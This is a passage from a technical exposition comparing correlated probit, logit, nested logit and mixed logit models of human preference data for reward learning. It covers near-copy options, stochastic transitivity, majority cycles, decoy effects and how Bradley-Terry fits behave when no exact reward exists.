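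The difference comes from the upper tails of the distributions. A response usually needs a high utility to beat nine others. As utility increases, the ratio of a Gaussian density with mean 1 to one with mean 0 keeps growing, while the ratio for two Gumbel densities levels off. The shape of the noise distribution makes little difference when there are only two or three responses, as in most comparisons by annotators. Someone who uses pairwise data to predict the best of a large batch should be more careful about that shape.

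### Changing only the correlation

Now all three options have the same mean and unit variance. The noise terms of options 2 and 3 have correlation $\rho$, and the noise of option 1 is independent of both. Option 1 wins if $U_1 - U_2$ and $U_1 - U_3$ are both positive. Each difference has variance 2. Their covariance is $1+\rho$, where the 1 comes from the shared $U_1$ and the $\rho$ from the correlation between options 2 and 3, so their correlation is $c = (1+\rho)/2$.

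Geometry gives the probability that both are positive. Picture a cloud of points in the plane, Gaussian and equally dense in every direction from the origin. Two straight lines through the origin can represent the two conditions, each of which holds on one side of its line. The region where both hold is a wedge with its point at the centre of the cloud. A correlation of $c$ corresponds to a wedge angle of $\pi - \arccos c$, and since the cloud is round, the wedge contains that angle's share of the full circle:

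$$P(1) = \frac{\pi - \arccos c}{2\pi} = \frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

| Correlation between options 2 and 3 | Option 1's share of three | Options 2 and 3, each | Any option in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 30.8% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 42.8% | 28.6% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 46.4% | 26.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50% |

The last row gives the correct shares for the red bus and blue bus example, where option 1 is the car. A logit model fitted to the pairs would predict the first row whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 1, its error is 17 points, about eight times the effect of changing the shape in the previous example.

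The error can be large even when the copies are imperfect. At a correlation of 0.95, though, option 1's choice probability is still almost 4 percentage points below one half, because two slightly different rivals give the chooser two chances to find something better.

The last column is the same in every row because the means are equal, which makes the numerator in the pair formula 0, so the covariance has no effect. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use this case to illustrate why pairwise data cannot in general determine $\Sigma$.

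### Differing tastes as a source of correlation

Differing tastes make the utilities of similar responses correlated, as in the earlier example of annotators who like brevity. Hausman and Wise put both ideas in the subtitle of their 1978 paper, *Discrete Decisions Recognizing Interdependence and Heterogeneous Preferences*.

To cover several tastes at once, describe response $i$ by a list of features $\varphi_i$, such as its length, its formality and the number of examples in it. An annotator values the response at $w\cdot\varphi_i + e_i$, where the weights $w$ are the annotator's tastes and $e_i$ is independent noise with variance $s^2$. Suppose that across the population $w$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\bar w$ and covariance matrix $\Omega$. Then the utilities are jointly Gaussian, with

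$$\mu_i = \bar w\cdot\varphi_i, \qquad \Sigma_{ij} = \varphi_i^{\top}\Omega\,\varphi_j \quad (i \neq j), \qquad \Sigma_{ii} = \varphi_i^{\top}\Omega\,\varphi_i + s^2 .$$

The variance of the difference between two responses is

$$\sigma_{ij}^2 = (\varphi_i - \varphi_j)^{\top}\Omega\,(\varphi_i - \varphi_j) + 2s^2 .$$

Only features on which the two responses differ contribute to the first term. If the two responses have identical features, the tastes cancel and only the independent noise remains.

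For example, suppose one answer about tides uses an analogy and two others use an equation. Annotators' tastes for analogies and for equations vary independently, each with variance 0.8, and the remaining noise in each answer's utility has variance 0.2. Every answer's utility then has unit variance, the two answers with equations have correlation 0.8, and the answer with the analogy is independent of both. If the means are equal, this is the case in the table's third row, where the answer with the analogy gets 42.8 per cent of the votes.

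If the reward of one of the answers with an equation rises by 0.5, its share rises from 50 to 79 per cent against the other equation answer, but only to 64 per cent against the analogy, because most annotators who dislike equations still choose the analogy. A logit model with these rewards must predict the same share in both comparisons.

The derivation also reduces the number of parameters. With $d$ features, $\Omega$ has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries however many responses there are, and the model gives a covariance even for a response that no annotator has seen. But any error in the list of features or in the assumption that tastes are Gaussian carries over into the model. For example, if the average weight on accuracy is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model implies that about 2 per cent of annotators prefer inaccurate answers.

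Random tastes can also be combined with Gumbel noise. In the resulting model, which economists call mixed logit, the weights vary between people and each person's remaining noise is independent Gumbel. Huch and Keane (2026), in *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*, point out that this removes IIA only for the population. Each person's choices still obey it once their tastes are fixed. McFadden and Train (2000) showed that mixed logit can approximate a very broad class of choice models, but Huch and Keane object that this depends on choosing suitable functions of the features and a suitable distribution of tastes, neither of which the analyst knows. They add that mixed probit models have the same approximation property.

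Huch and Keane tested the remaining assumption, that the noise on each shopping occasion is independent across products, using NielsenIQ data on households' laundry detergent purchases. Their model allowed each household its own lasting tastes. They strongly rejected independence, and allowing for correlation materially changed the predictions about which products shoppers would switch to.

Huch and Keane fitted correlated probit models and "correlated-Gumbel" models, which linearly mix independent Gumbel draws to produce the desired covariances. A correlated-Gumbel model scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In this dataset at least, the evidence that the noise is correlated is not evidence that it is Gaussian. It is unknown how far this result, which comes from choices between detergents, applies to choices between texts.

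### The cost of a covariance matrix

If its parameters are not computed from features, a correlated probit model for $n$ options has $n$ means and $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries in $\Sigma$, or $n(n+3)/2$ parameters in total. That is 9 parameters for three options, 65 for ten and 230 for twenty.

Not all of these parameters affect choices, because only differences between utilities matter and the overall scale is arbitrary. Choices could determine 4, 53 and 208 parameters, compared with 2, 9 and 19 in the logit model. *Exercise 4* (Train and Croissant, 2026) uses data on 453 commuters who travel by bus, car, carpool or rail. The software subtracts the utility of the bus from the other three and estimates the $3\times3$ covariance matrix of the differences with its first entry fixed at 1, which leaves five free entries.

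Because of such conventions, a single entry of a fitted $\Sigma$ is hard to interpret. As with the pony and the two bicycles, when there are only three options, independent noise of unequal size can produce the same choice probabilities as correlated noise. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, replacing the correlated noise with independent noise of variances 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2 would leave every choice probability unchanged.

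For a pair of options, computing the choice probability takes a single evaluation of $\Phi$. For three or more, the probability that option $i$ is chosen is the integral of a multivariate Gaussian density over the region where $U_i$ is largest, which in general has no closed form. The arcsine formula is an exception, but it requires equal means. When the means differ, the point of the wedge moves away from the centre of the cloud, and the angle no longer determines the probability.

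For a fixed $\Sigma$, the probit log-likelihood is concave in the means, as in the logit model, but concavity is not guaranteed when $\Sigma$ is estimated as well.

### Simulating a choice probability

The obvious way to approximate the integral is to draw the utilities at random many times and compute the fraction of draws in which option $i$ has the highest utility. But a rare choice may never occur in the simulation, which makes its estimated probability 0 and the logarithm $-\infty$. A tiny change in the parameters also usually leaves the fraction unchanged, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow.

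The GHK algorithm, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane, avoids both. *6. Multinomial probit*, a guide to the statistics package mlogit, describes how the algorithm splits the joint event that every rival has lower utility than the chosen option into a sequence of one-dimensional events. Suppose the annotator chose option $i$ from four, and the rivals are numbered 1, 2 and 3.

1. Subtract the utility of the chosen option from each rival's. The difference $D_j = U_j - U_i$ has mean $m_j = \mu_j - \mu_i$, and option $i$ wins if all three differences are negative.

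2. Factor the covariance matrix of the differences as $LL^{\top}$, where $L$ has zeros above its diagonal (the Cholesky factor). The differences are then sums of independent standard normal variables $\eta_1, \eta_2, \eta_3$:

$$\begin{aligned} D_1 &= m_1 + L_{11}\eta_1,\\ D_2 &= m_2 + L_{21}\eta_1 + L_{22}\eta_2,\\ D_3 &= m_3 + L_{31}\eta_1 + L_{32}\eta_2 + L_{33}\eta_3. \end{aligned}$$

3. Compute the probability that rival 1 loses, which is $q_1 = \Phi(-m_1/L_{11})$.

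4. Draw a value of $\eta_1$ from the part of the normal distribution in which rival 1 does lose, that is, below $-m_1/L_{11}$. A uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 supplies it, as $\eta_1 = \Phi^{-1}(u\,q_1)$.

5. Given this $\eta_1$, compute the probability that rival 2 loses as well, $q_2 = \Phi\big(-(m_2 + L_{21}\eta_1)/L_{22}\big)$, and draw $\eta_2$ from the part of its distribution in which that happens.

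6. Compute $q_3 = \Phi\big(-(m_3 + L_{31}\eta_1 + L_{32}\eta_2)/L_{33}\big)$. The last rival needs no draw.

7. Multiply to get $q_1 q_2 q_3$, repeat the procedure with new random numbers, and average the products.

The three equally good options with correlation 0.8 give a smaller example. There are two rivals, and $L_{11}$ is 1.414, $L_{21}$ is 1.273 and $L_{22}$ is 0.616. The first probability $q_1$ is 0.5. If $u$ is 0.5, then $\eta_1$ is −0.67, $q_2$ is 0.918 and the product $q_1 q_2$ is 0.459. If $u$ is 0.1 or 0.9, the product is 0.500 or 0.301, respectively. The average of the three products is 0.420, close to the exact probability of 0.428.

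Every product lies strictly between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the parameters. The products also vary less than the zeros and ones in the simple count. With 100 draws in this example, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for GHK and about 5 for counting. GHK's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, as Huch and Keane note, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The whole calculation must also run again for every observed choice each time the optimiser tries new parameters.

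Train's *Simulation Methods for Probit and Related Models Based on Convenient Error Partitioning* describes a simpler method for cases where the correlation comes from random tastes. The simulator draws the tastes first, then computes the probability of the observed choice given those tastes. This probability is much easier to compute because the remaining noise is independent once the tastes are fixed.

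Bayesian methods avoid the integral. They treat each person's utilities as unknowns and alternate between drawing utilities that agree with the observed choices and drawing parameters that agree with those utilities, a procedure called Gibbs sampling. *Alternative Computational Approaches to Inference in the Multinomial Probit Model* (Geweke, Keane and Runkle) compared Gibbs sampling with two kinds of estimator based on simulated probabilities. Gibbs sampling performed slightly better in two experiments with artificial data on seven options.

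### Larger sets of options

For a long time, seven options was close to the practical limit. As late as 2024, *Computationally Efficient Estimation of Large Probit Models* described applications of existing methods as largely limited to fewer than ten options. Gibbs sampling slows down because each draw of a person's utilities must be consistent with the observed choice, and these constrained draws take a lot of computation when there are many options.

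One remedy is to restrict $\Sigma$ by assuming that a few common factors produce the correlations, as Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering (2020) do in *Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model*. With $q$ factors, each option has $q$ loadings and its own variance, so twenty options and two factors need 60 parameters instead of the 210 in a full covariance matrix. This is mathematically the random-taste model, but with unknown features that must be estimated from the data. Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering report that their model performs significantly better on large choice sets than earlier probit specifications.

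*Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a general covariance matrix and uses a faster approximation. A neural network takes a person's choice and the features of the options and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the utilities that might have led to the choice. Training adjusts the network and the probit model together so that the utilities reproduce the choices and stay close to what the probit model predicts. The rule "choose the largest" has no useful gradient, so the paper replaces it with a smooth approximation that uses Gumbel noise.

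The method fits a model with 20 options to one million observations in about 28 minutes, roughly 36 times faster than an earlier variational method by Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering, and recovers the parameters more accurately. It gives only point estimates, so measuring their uncertainty requires refitting the model to resampled data, which is practical at this speed.

Huch and Keane instead train a neural network once to calculate the choice probabilities for any means and covariances. They simulate a million choices for each training example, and the network learns both the resulting shares and how these change with the parameters. Its design guarantees that the probabilities stay the same when a constant is added to all utilities or when utilities and noise are rescaled together, and that they follow the options when these are relabelled. An analyst can then use the network in place of the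 softmax in a logit likelihood. In simulations with the same amount of computation, the resulting estimates matched or beat those from GHK. One network can handle several set sizes, such as three, four and five options, though larger sets generally need larger networks.

These methods still have difficulty with near-copies. When two options have perfectly correlated noise of equal size, the one with the higher mean is always chosen over the other, so a tiny change in the means can make the probabilities jump. Huch and Keane's guarantee that their network can approximate the true probabilities does not cover such cases, and GHK has to divide by a diagonal entry of $L$ that becomes 0. Paraphrases of the same answer come close to this situation.

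Training a reward model on pairs avoids most of this computation, since each comparison takes one evaluation of $\Phi$. The harder problem is specifying $\Sigma$. Shoppers and commuters choose repeatedly from the same few options, but a chatbot's responses are mostly new, so a table of covariances for the responses in the training data would not help with the next prompt. The covariance has to be a function of the text, as it is in the random-taste model, where $\varphi$ could be the features a neural network computes from each response.

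## Which preference patterns each model can represent

A covariance matrix is worth adding only if people's preferences contain patterns that a simpler model cannot reproduce. One such pattern arises when two options are near-copies, like the red and blue buses, and the correlated probit model can reproduce it while the logit model cannot. The models also differ in the sets of pairwise percentages they allow, which matters because annotators mostly compare pairs.

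### Three grades of transitivity

Suppose most annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ and most prefer $b$ to $c$. Stochastic transitivity is a family of conditions on how many must then prefer $a$ to $c$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{weak:}\quad & P(a \succ c) \ge \tfrac12,\\
\text{moderate:}\quad & P(a \succ c) \ge \min\{P(a \succ b),\, P(b \succ c)\},\\
\text{strong:}\quad & P(a \succ c) \ge \max\{P(a \succ b),\, P(b \succ c)\}.
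\end{aligned}$$

If the first two percentages are 60 and 80, the third must be at least 50 under the weak condition, 60 under the moderate and 80 under the strong. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses a slightly stricter moderate condition, in which the third percentage must exceed the smaller of the other two unless all three are equal. No finite dataset is enough to distinguish the two versions.

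The logit model always satisfies the strong condition. The reward gap between $a$ and $c$ is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and larger gaps give larger percentages because the model uses the same rising curve for every pair. The argument holds for any rising curve, so it also applies to independent Gaussian noise of equal variance and to any other noise that is independent and identically distributed.

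The correlated probit model divides the gap between two answers' means by $\sigma_{ij}$, the standard deviation of the difference between their noise terms, which can vary from pair to pair. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the same answer about tides, except that $b$ contains a small error, and $c$ is an answer in a different style. Their means are 1, 0.5 and 0. The noise in $a$ and $b$ nearly cancels, so $\sigma_{ab}$ is 0.25, while $\sigma_{bc}$ and $\sigma_{ac}$ are both 1.4.

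| Preference | Gap in means | $\sigma_{ij}$ | Correlated probit | Bradley-Terry fitted to the first two pairs | Bradley-Terry fitted to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 86.4% |
| $b$ over $c$ | 0.5 | 1.4 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 52.6% |
| $a$ over $c$ | 1 | 1.4 | 76.2% | 98.7% | 87.6% |

Strong transitivity would require at least 97.7 per cent in the last row. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lopsided first row implies a large difference in quality. The model adds the log odds from the first two rows, 3.76 and 0.57, and predicts 98.7 per cent for the last. If it is fitted to all three rows together, each prediction is wrong by about 11 percentage points.

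Such a violation requires $\sigma_{ij}$ to differ between pairs. Either correlation or unequal noise variances can cause this, so the violation does not prove that the noise is correlated. For example, independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.03125 for $a$ and $b$ and 1.92875 for $c$ gives the same three percentages.

People and some animals violate strong transitivity. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. The inmates picked a slightly larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time over one of similar shape, but 67 per cent of the time over one of a different shape, although the two smaller rectangles had equal areas and inmates chose each equally often when comparing them. Female túngara frogs preferred mating call B to A in 63 per cent of trials, A to C in 84 per cent and B to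 C in 69 per cent. Both cases satisfy moderate transitivity. A 1992 review that He and Natenzon quote found more generally that strong transitivity frequently fails, while moderate and weak transitivity often hold.

### Why the correlated probit model is moderately transitive

The standard deviation of a difference behaves like a distance. The difference between $a$ and $c$ is the sum of the differences between $a$ and $b$ and between $b$ and $c$, and the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. Hence $\sigma_{ac} \le \sigma_{ab} + \sigma_{bc}$, and if $\mu_a \ge \mu_b \ge \mu_c$,

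$$\frac{\mu_a - \mu_c}{\sigma_{ac}} \;\ge\; \frac{(\mu_a - \mu_b) + (\mu_b - \mu_c)}{\sigma_{ab} + \sigma_{bc}} .$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the ratios for the other two pairs, so it is at least as large as the smaller of those ratios. Applying $\Phi$ to both sides gives moderate transitivity.

He and Natenzon proved a converse for a wider class of models. A set of pairwise probabilities is moderately transitive if and only if it has the form

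$$P(i \succ j) = F\!\left(\frac{u(i) - u(j)}{d(i,j)}\right),$$

where $F$ is an increasing curve with $F(x) = 1 - F(-x)$ and $d$ is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The correlated probit model is the case in which $F$ is $\Phi$ and $d(i,j)$ is $\sigma_{ij}$. Because the theorem leaves $F$ and $d$ free, it doesn't promise that every moderately transitive pattern fits a correlated probit model. He and Natenzon construct a pattern over six options that satisfies the condition but that no random utility model can produce.

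Moderate transitivity still rules out many preference patterns. When three options have a clear majority ranking, the three pairwise choice percentages can come in six orders of size. Weak transitivity allows all six, moderate transitivity allows four and strong transitivity allows two. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders allowed by weak transitivity.

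According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the error in estimating $n$ items' pairwise probabilities shrinks roughly as $1/n$ under strong transitivity, but the two weaker conditions alone don't permit meaningful estimation. A developer who gives up strong transitivity therefore has to assume something else, such as a covariance that depends on features of the responses.

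### Majority cycles and camps

In a majority cycle, most annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, most prefer $b$ to $c$, and most prefer $c$ to $a$. No covariance matrix can produce this pattern, which violates even weak transitivity. Since $\Phi(x)$ exceeds one half exactly when $x$ is positive, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is always positive, most annotators prefer $i$ to $j$ exactly when $\mu_i > \mu_j$. Correlation therefore changes the size of a majority but not which option it favors. A cycle would need $\mu_a > \mu_b > \mu_c > \mu_a$, which is impossible.

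A population's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank the options, from best to worst, as $a, b, c$, as $b, c, a$ and as $c, a, b$. Two thirds of the population then prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$ and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. This is the Condorcet paradox, and He and Natenzon use it to show that a random utility model can violate weak transitivity. No random utility model can make all three majorities larger than two thirds, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences.

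Individuals may be less prone to cycles than groups. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a conference abstract, reports that each of the 28 people tested made moral choices consistent with a single transitive preference plus noise. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that cycles in preference data come mainly from pooling people who disagree.

A cycle can arise without correlation. Suppose three independent dice each show three numbers, with each number on two faces. Die A has 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. All three have a mean of 5, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. The cycle arises because the dice have differently shaped distributions, and the probit model rules it out by assuming Gaussian noise.

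A population split into two camps is easier to represent. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40 per cent always prefer the longer. If they compare a short, a medium and a long answer in pairs, the shorter answer gets 60 per cent of the choices in every pair. A correlated probit model reproduces this with a Gaussian taste for brevity whose mean is about a quarter of its standard deviation. The short and long answers differ twice as much in brevity as either does from the medium one, which doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of their utility difference, so the percentage stays at 60. When annotators choose among all three answers, the model correctly gives 60 per cent to the short answer, 40 to the long one and none to the medium one. It describes a smooth spread of tastes instead of two camps, but the choice percentages are the same.

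A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same pairs, each equally frequent, gives the answers rewards of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. For a choice among all three, it predicts shares of 43, 33 and 25 per cent (rounded), with the 33 per cent going to the medium answer, even though it is nobody's favourite.

### Nested logit and mixed logit

Economists have two standard ways to keep Gumbel noise while giving up independence. Nested logit sorts the options into groups called nests and lets the noise be correlated within each nest. Nest $k$, written $B_k$, has a parameter $\lambda_k$ between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing option $i$ from nest $k$ is

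$$P(i) = \frac{S_k^{\lambda_k}}{\sum_l S_l^{\lambda_l}} \times \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda_k}}{S_k}, \qquad S_k = \sum_{j \in B_k} e^{r_j/\lambda_k}.$$

The left-hand factor is the probability of choosing something in the nest, and the right-hand factor is the probability of choosing $i$ from among the nest's members. For a pair in the same nest, this reduces to Bradley-Terry with the reward gap divided by $\lambda_k$. For a pair in different nests, the gap is not scaled, so He and Natenzon interpret $\lambda_k$ as the distance between options in the nest. Nested logit is moderately transitive for the same reason as the correlated probit model.

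If a car and two buses all have the same reward and the buses share a nest, the car's share is $1/(1+2^{\lambda})$. This is a third when $\lambda$ is 1 (the ordinary logit model) and approaches one half as $\lambda$ approaches 0. The correlation within a nest is $1-\lambda^2$. When the correlation is 0.8, the car gets 42.3 per cent, against 42.8 per cent in the probit model with the same correlation. The nested model, which keeps the Gumbel shape, therefore differs from probit by half a percentage point here, whereas the ordinary logit model, which ignores the correlation, differs by more than nine.

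Nested logit has closed-form choice probabilities, so it needs no simulation. But the analyst has to choose the nests, and each option belongs to only one. This works better for buses and cars than for text, because an answer can resemble one answer in length and another in its use of an analogy.

Mixed logit, the model with random tastes and Gumbel noise described earlier, avoids that choice. Writing $G$ for the distribution of the tastes $w$ in the population, it averages the softmax over people:

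$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{w\cdot\varphi_i}}{\sum_j e^{w\cdot\varphi_j}}\, dG(w).$$

$G$ can have any shape, including a Gaussian or a distribution with all its weight on a few points, each representing a camp. If each camp's rewards in the three-camp example fall by equal steps from its favourite option to its least favourite, steps of 1 give each preference in the cycle a majority of 52.7 per cent, steps of 3 give 63.6 per cent and steps of 5 give 66.2 per cent. Larger steps bring mixed logit as close to the two-thirds cycle as one likes. If $G$ is Gaussian, mixed logit cannot produce a cycle, because every utility difference is again symmetrical around its mean.

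*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) proved that mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model to any desired accuracy. The proof starts from the true utility function.

1. Approximate each person's utility by a polynomial in the options' observed features. The coefficients differ between people and serve as the random tastes.

2. Add independent Gumbel noise to every utility, scaled down until it rarely changes which option is best.

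3. For a person with given coefficients, the choice probabilities are now a softmax. Averaging over people gives a mixed logit model whose probabilities are close to the true ones.

The theorem assumes a bounded, continuous utility function, a limit on the size of the choice set, options that differ in their observed features, and no ties. McFadden and Train remark that independent Gaussian noise would also work in the second step but would take more computation. The random coefficients represent people's preferences, and the Gumbel noise is used for convenience.

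The independence assumption limits the logit model more than the Gumbel shape does. A model with independent and identically distributed Gaussian noise still imposes strong transitivity and predicts the wrong choice shares for near-copies. Making utilities depend on shared tastes removes both restrictions, even if the remaining noise is Gumbel. The shape of the taste distribution can still affect which preference patterns are possible, including majority cycles.

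McFadden and Train acknowledge that choosing features and a taste distribution is difficult, that the theorem doesn't give the number of terms the polynomial needs, and that the data may not determine the parameters. They also cite simulation studies in which fairly simple distributions captured complex patterns. The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to a mixed logit model with a short, fixed list of features.

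### Decoy effects

No random utility model can represent certain preference patterns. Suppose annotators split evenly between a long, thorough answer and a short one with little detail. The developer then adds a third answer that is as long as the first but less thorough. Hardly anyone chooses it, but it makes the first answer look better by comparison, and the first answer's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Marketing researchers have studied this pattern, called a decoy effect, since the early 1980s.

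In a random utility model, someone who picks the thorough answer from the three gives it a higher utility than both of the others. The same utilities would make that person pick it from the original two. Adding an option can therefore take votes from the thorough answer but never add any, a property called regularity. Regularity holds for noise of any shape, size or correlation. The proof assumes only that an option's utility doesn't depend on what else is on offer, and a decoy effect breaks that assumption.

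He and Natenzon consider regularity reasonable for a population of consistent people with different tastes, but perhaps not for one person's variable choices. A model of decoys has to let each option's reward depend on the whole menu. McFadden described such a model, the "mother logit", in 1984. McFadden and Train explain that it keeps the softmax but computes each score from the features of all the options, so it can approximate choice behaviour that no random utility model allows. However, it no longer assigns each response a single score, which RLHF needs.

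### What a Bradley-Terry fit returns when no reward fits

A developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model to any of these patterns, and the software will return a set of rewards without complaint. A simple criterion tells whether those rewards can be exact. For each compared pair, take the log odds

$$\ell_{ij} = \log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} .$$

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log odds of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ are $\ell_{ij} = r_i - r_j$. The log odds around any closed loop then sum to zero, because each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) states that when the compared pairs connect all the responses and no probability is 0 or 1, some set of rewards fits the probabilities exactly if and only if the sum around every loop is zero. Luce gave the version for triples in 1959.

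*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies the criterion to the two-thirds cycle, whose sum is $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. The sum can also be non-zero without a majority cycle. In the earlier example with 97.7, 64.0 and 76.2 per cent, every majority agrees with the ranking $a, b, c$, but the sum is 3.17.

Xing tested the criterion on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could explain made up 4.2 per cent of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and it reached 4.2 per cent in fewer than one simulation in a hundred. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the excess over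 sampling noise was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side.

This test rejects the combination of a logistic curve and a single score per model. The curve is unlikely to be the main problem, because over the range of these votes, switching to a normal curve would change the sum for a triangle by less than 0.1. Xing attributes the misfit to annotators' attention, which makes some differences harder to notice than others, but acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could also cause it.

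When exact rewards don't exist, the fit depends on which pairs the annotators compared. If they compared every pair equally often, the likelihood is at its peak when, for every response $i$,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j).$$

The right-hand side is the response's total win rate against all the others, which is its Borda count in voting theory, up to a constant factor. The rewards rank the responses in the same order. To see this, define $f(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j)$, where the sum now includes every response. By the equation, $f(r_i)$ equals the total win rate of $i$ plus one half. Since $f$ is increasing and is the same for every response, a higher reward means a higher win rate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives this result.

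The argument requires every response to face the same mix of opponents. A pipeline meets this condition if it draws both responses to a prompt independently from the same policy, though opponents that the policy produces more often count for more. The exact match with win rates is also specific to the logistic curve. Fitting a normal curve gives more weight to lopsided comparisons, so it can rank responses differently when their win rates are close.

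If annotators compare some pairs more often than others, the fit can return almost any order. In the two-thirds cycle, equal sampling gives all three options the same reward. But if annotators compare $a$ with $b$ three times as often as they compare either with $c$, the fit ranks $a$ above $c$ and $c$ above $b$, although most people prefer $c$ to $a$ and $b$ to $c$. Xing shows that when all the percentages are close to 50, the fitted rewards are a weighted least-squares fit to the log odds, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons.

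A larger neural network cannot remove a cycle either. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into the information lost when the network gives different responses the same features and the loss added by forcing the remaining preferences into one score. Richer features lose less information but reveal more cycles. In experiments on real preference data, the total excess loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. With unlimited data, richer features can always reproduce the scores that coarser ones allow. Cycles therefore limit how much richer features help, but any increase in the total must come from finite data or the fitting procedure.

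### An added colour that changes the policy

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a case where the Borda ranking and the majority disagree. In a simulated population choosing a favourite colour, 60% rank blue first, then red, then green, and 40% rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by 60 to 40, but red always beats green. Borda therefore ranks red first, because its win rates against the other two colours sum to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green.

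The experimenters generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing a pair of colours uniformly and then a person to judge it. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained a policy against it with reinforcement learning, starting both from copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The trained policy answered "red" almost every time. When they repeated the procedure with only red and blue in the data, the new policy almost always answered "blue", although nobody's preference between the two colours had changed.

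If the three pairs are equally frequent, the fitted Bradley-Terry model puts red 0.31 ahead of blue. It therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but the true figure is 40 per cent. If annotators compared red with blue more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the model would rank blue first. A correlated probit model that fitted the pairs exactly would favour blue however often each pair was sampled, because the option most people prefer in a pair always gets the higher mean. It would fit the data by treating red and green as similar options, with red slightly better.

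The 58 per cent prediction for red and blue is wrong, but it is more debatable whether the policy is wrong to answer "red". Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the policy should follow the majority. However, red is everyone's first or second choice, while two fifths of the population put blue last. Comparisons record which option people prefer but not how strongly, so they cannot determine which answer is better.

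The proposed alternative is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution would beat in a majority vote on average. A policy trained towards it chose blue whether or not green was in the data. On the three-camp cycle, this policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the ordinary RLHF policy settled on green. These toy experiments used three one-word answers and little pressure to stay near the starting model, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it affects real chatbots.

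Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the change from blue to red as a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives in the social-choice sense. In that sense, a group's choice between two options must depend only on how its members rank those two. The procedure that turns people's rankings into a reward model violates this condition, because adding comparisons with green changed the fitted gap between red and blue. Luce's condition concerns choice probabilities when the menu changes, and the reward model in each experiment satisfies it, as every softmax does.

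The two conditions are connected. People choose blue over green by 60 to 40 when only those two are available, but by 60 to 0 when red is also available, which violates Luce's condition. If the population had satisfied that condition, the Bradley-Terry model would have fitted exactly, and comparisons with green could not have changed the gap between red and blue.

The table shows whether each model, with suitable parameters, can reproduce a pattern exactly or as closely as desired. The mixed logit entries apply when the analyst can choose any features and any distribution of tastes.

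| Pattern | Logit | Independent probit, equal variances | Correlated probit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies share one option's votes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three options violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three options violate moderate transitivity but satisfy weak | No | No | No | In some cases |
| Majority cycle, as with three camps | No | No | No | Yes, up to two thirds for each preference |
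| Two camps at opposite ends of one scale | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decoy raises another option's share | No | No | No | No |

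## Logistic and normal curves fitted to pairwise comparisons

Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance fails on the same preference patterns as independent Gumbel noise. For pairwise comparisons, the two models differ only in the link function, which maps a reward gap $t$ to $\sigma(t)$ in the logit model and $\Phi(t/s)$ in the probit model, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise difference.

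### Matching the curves

Since the unit of reward is arbitrary, a fair comparison first stretches one curve to match the other. The usual conversion is

$$\Phi(x) \approx \sigma(1.702\,x).$$

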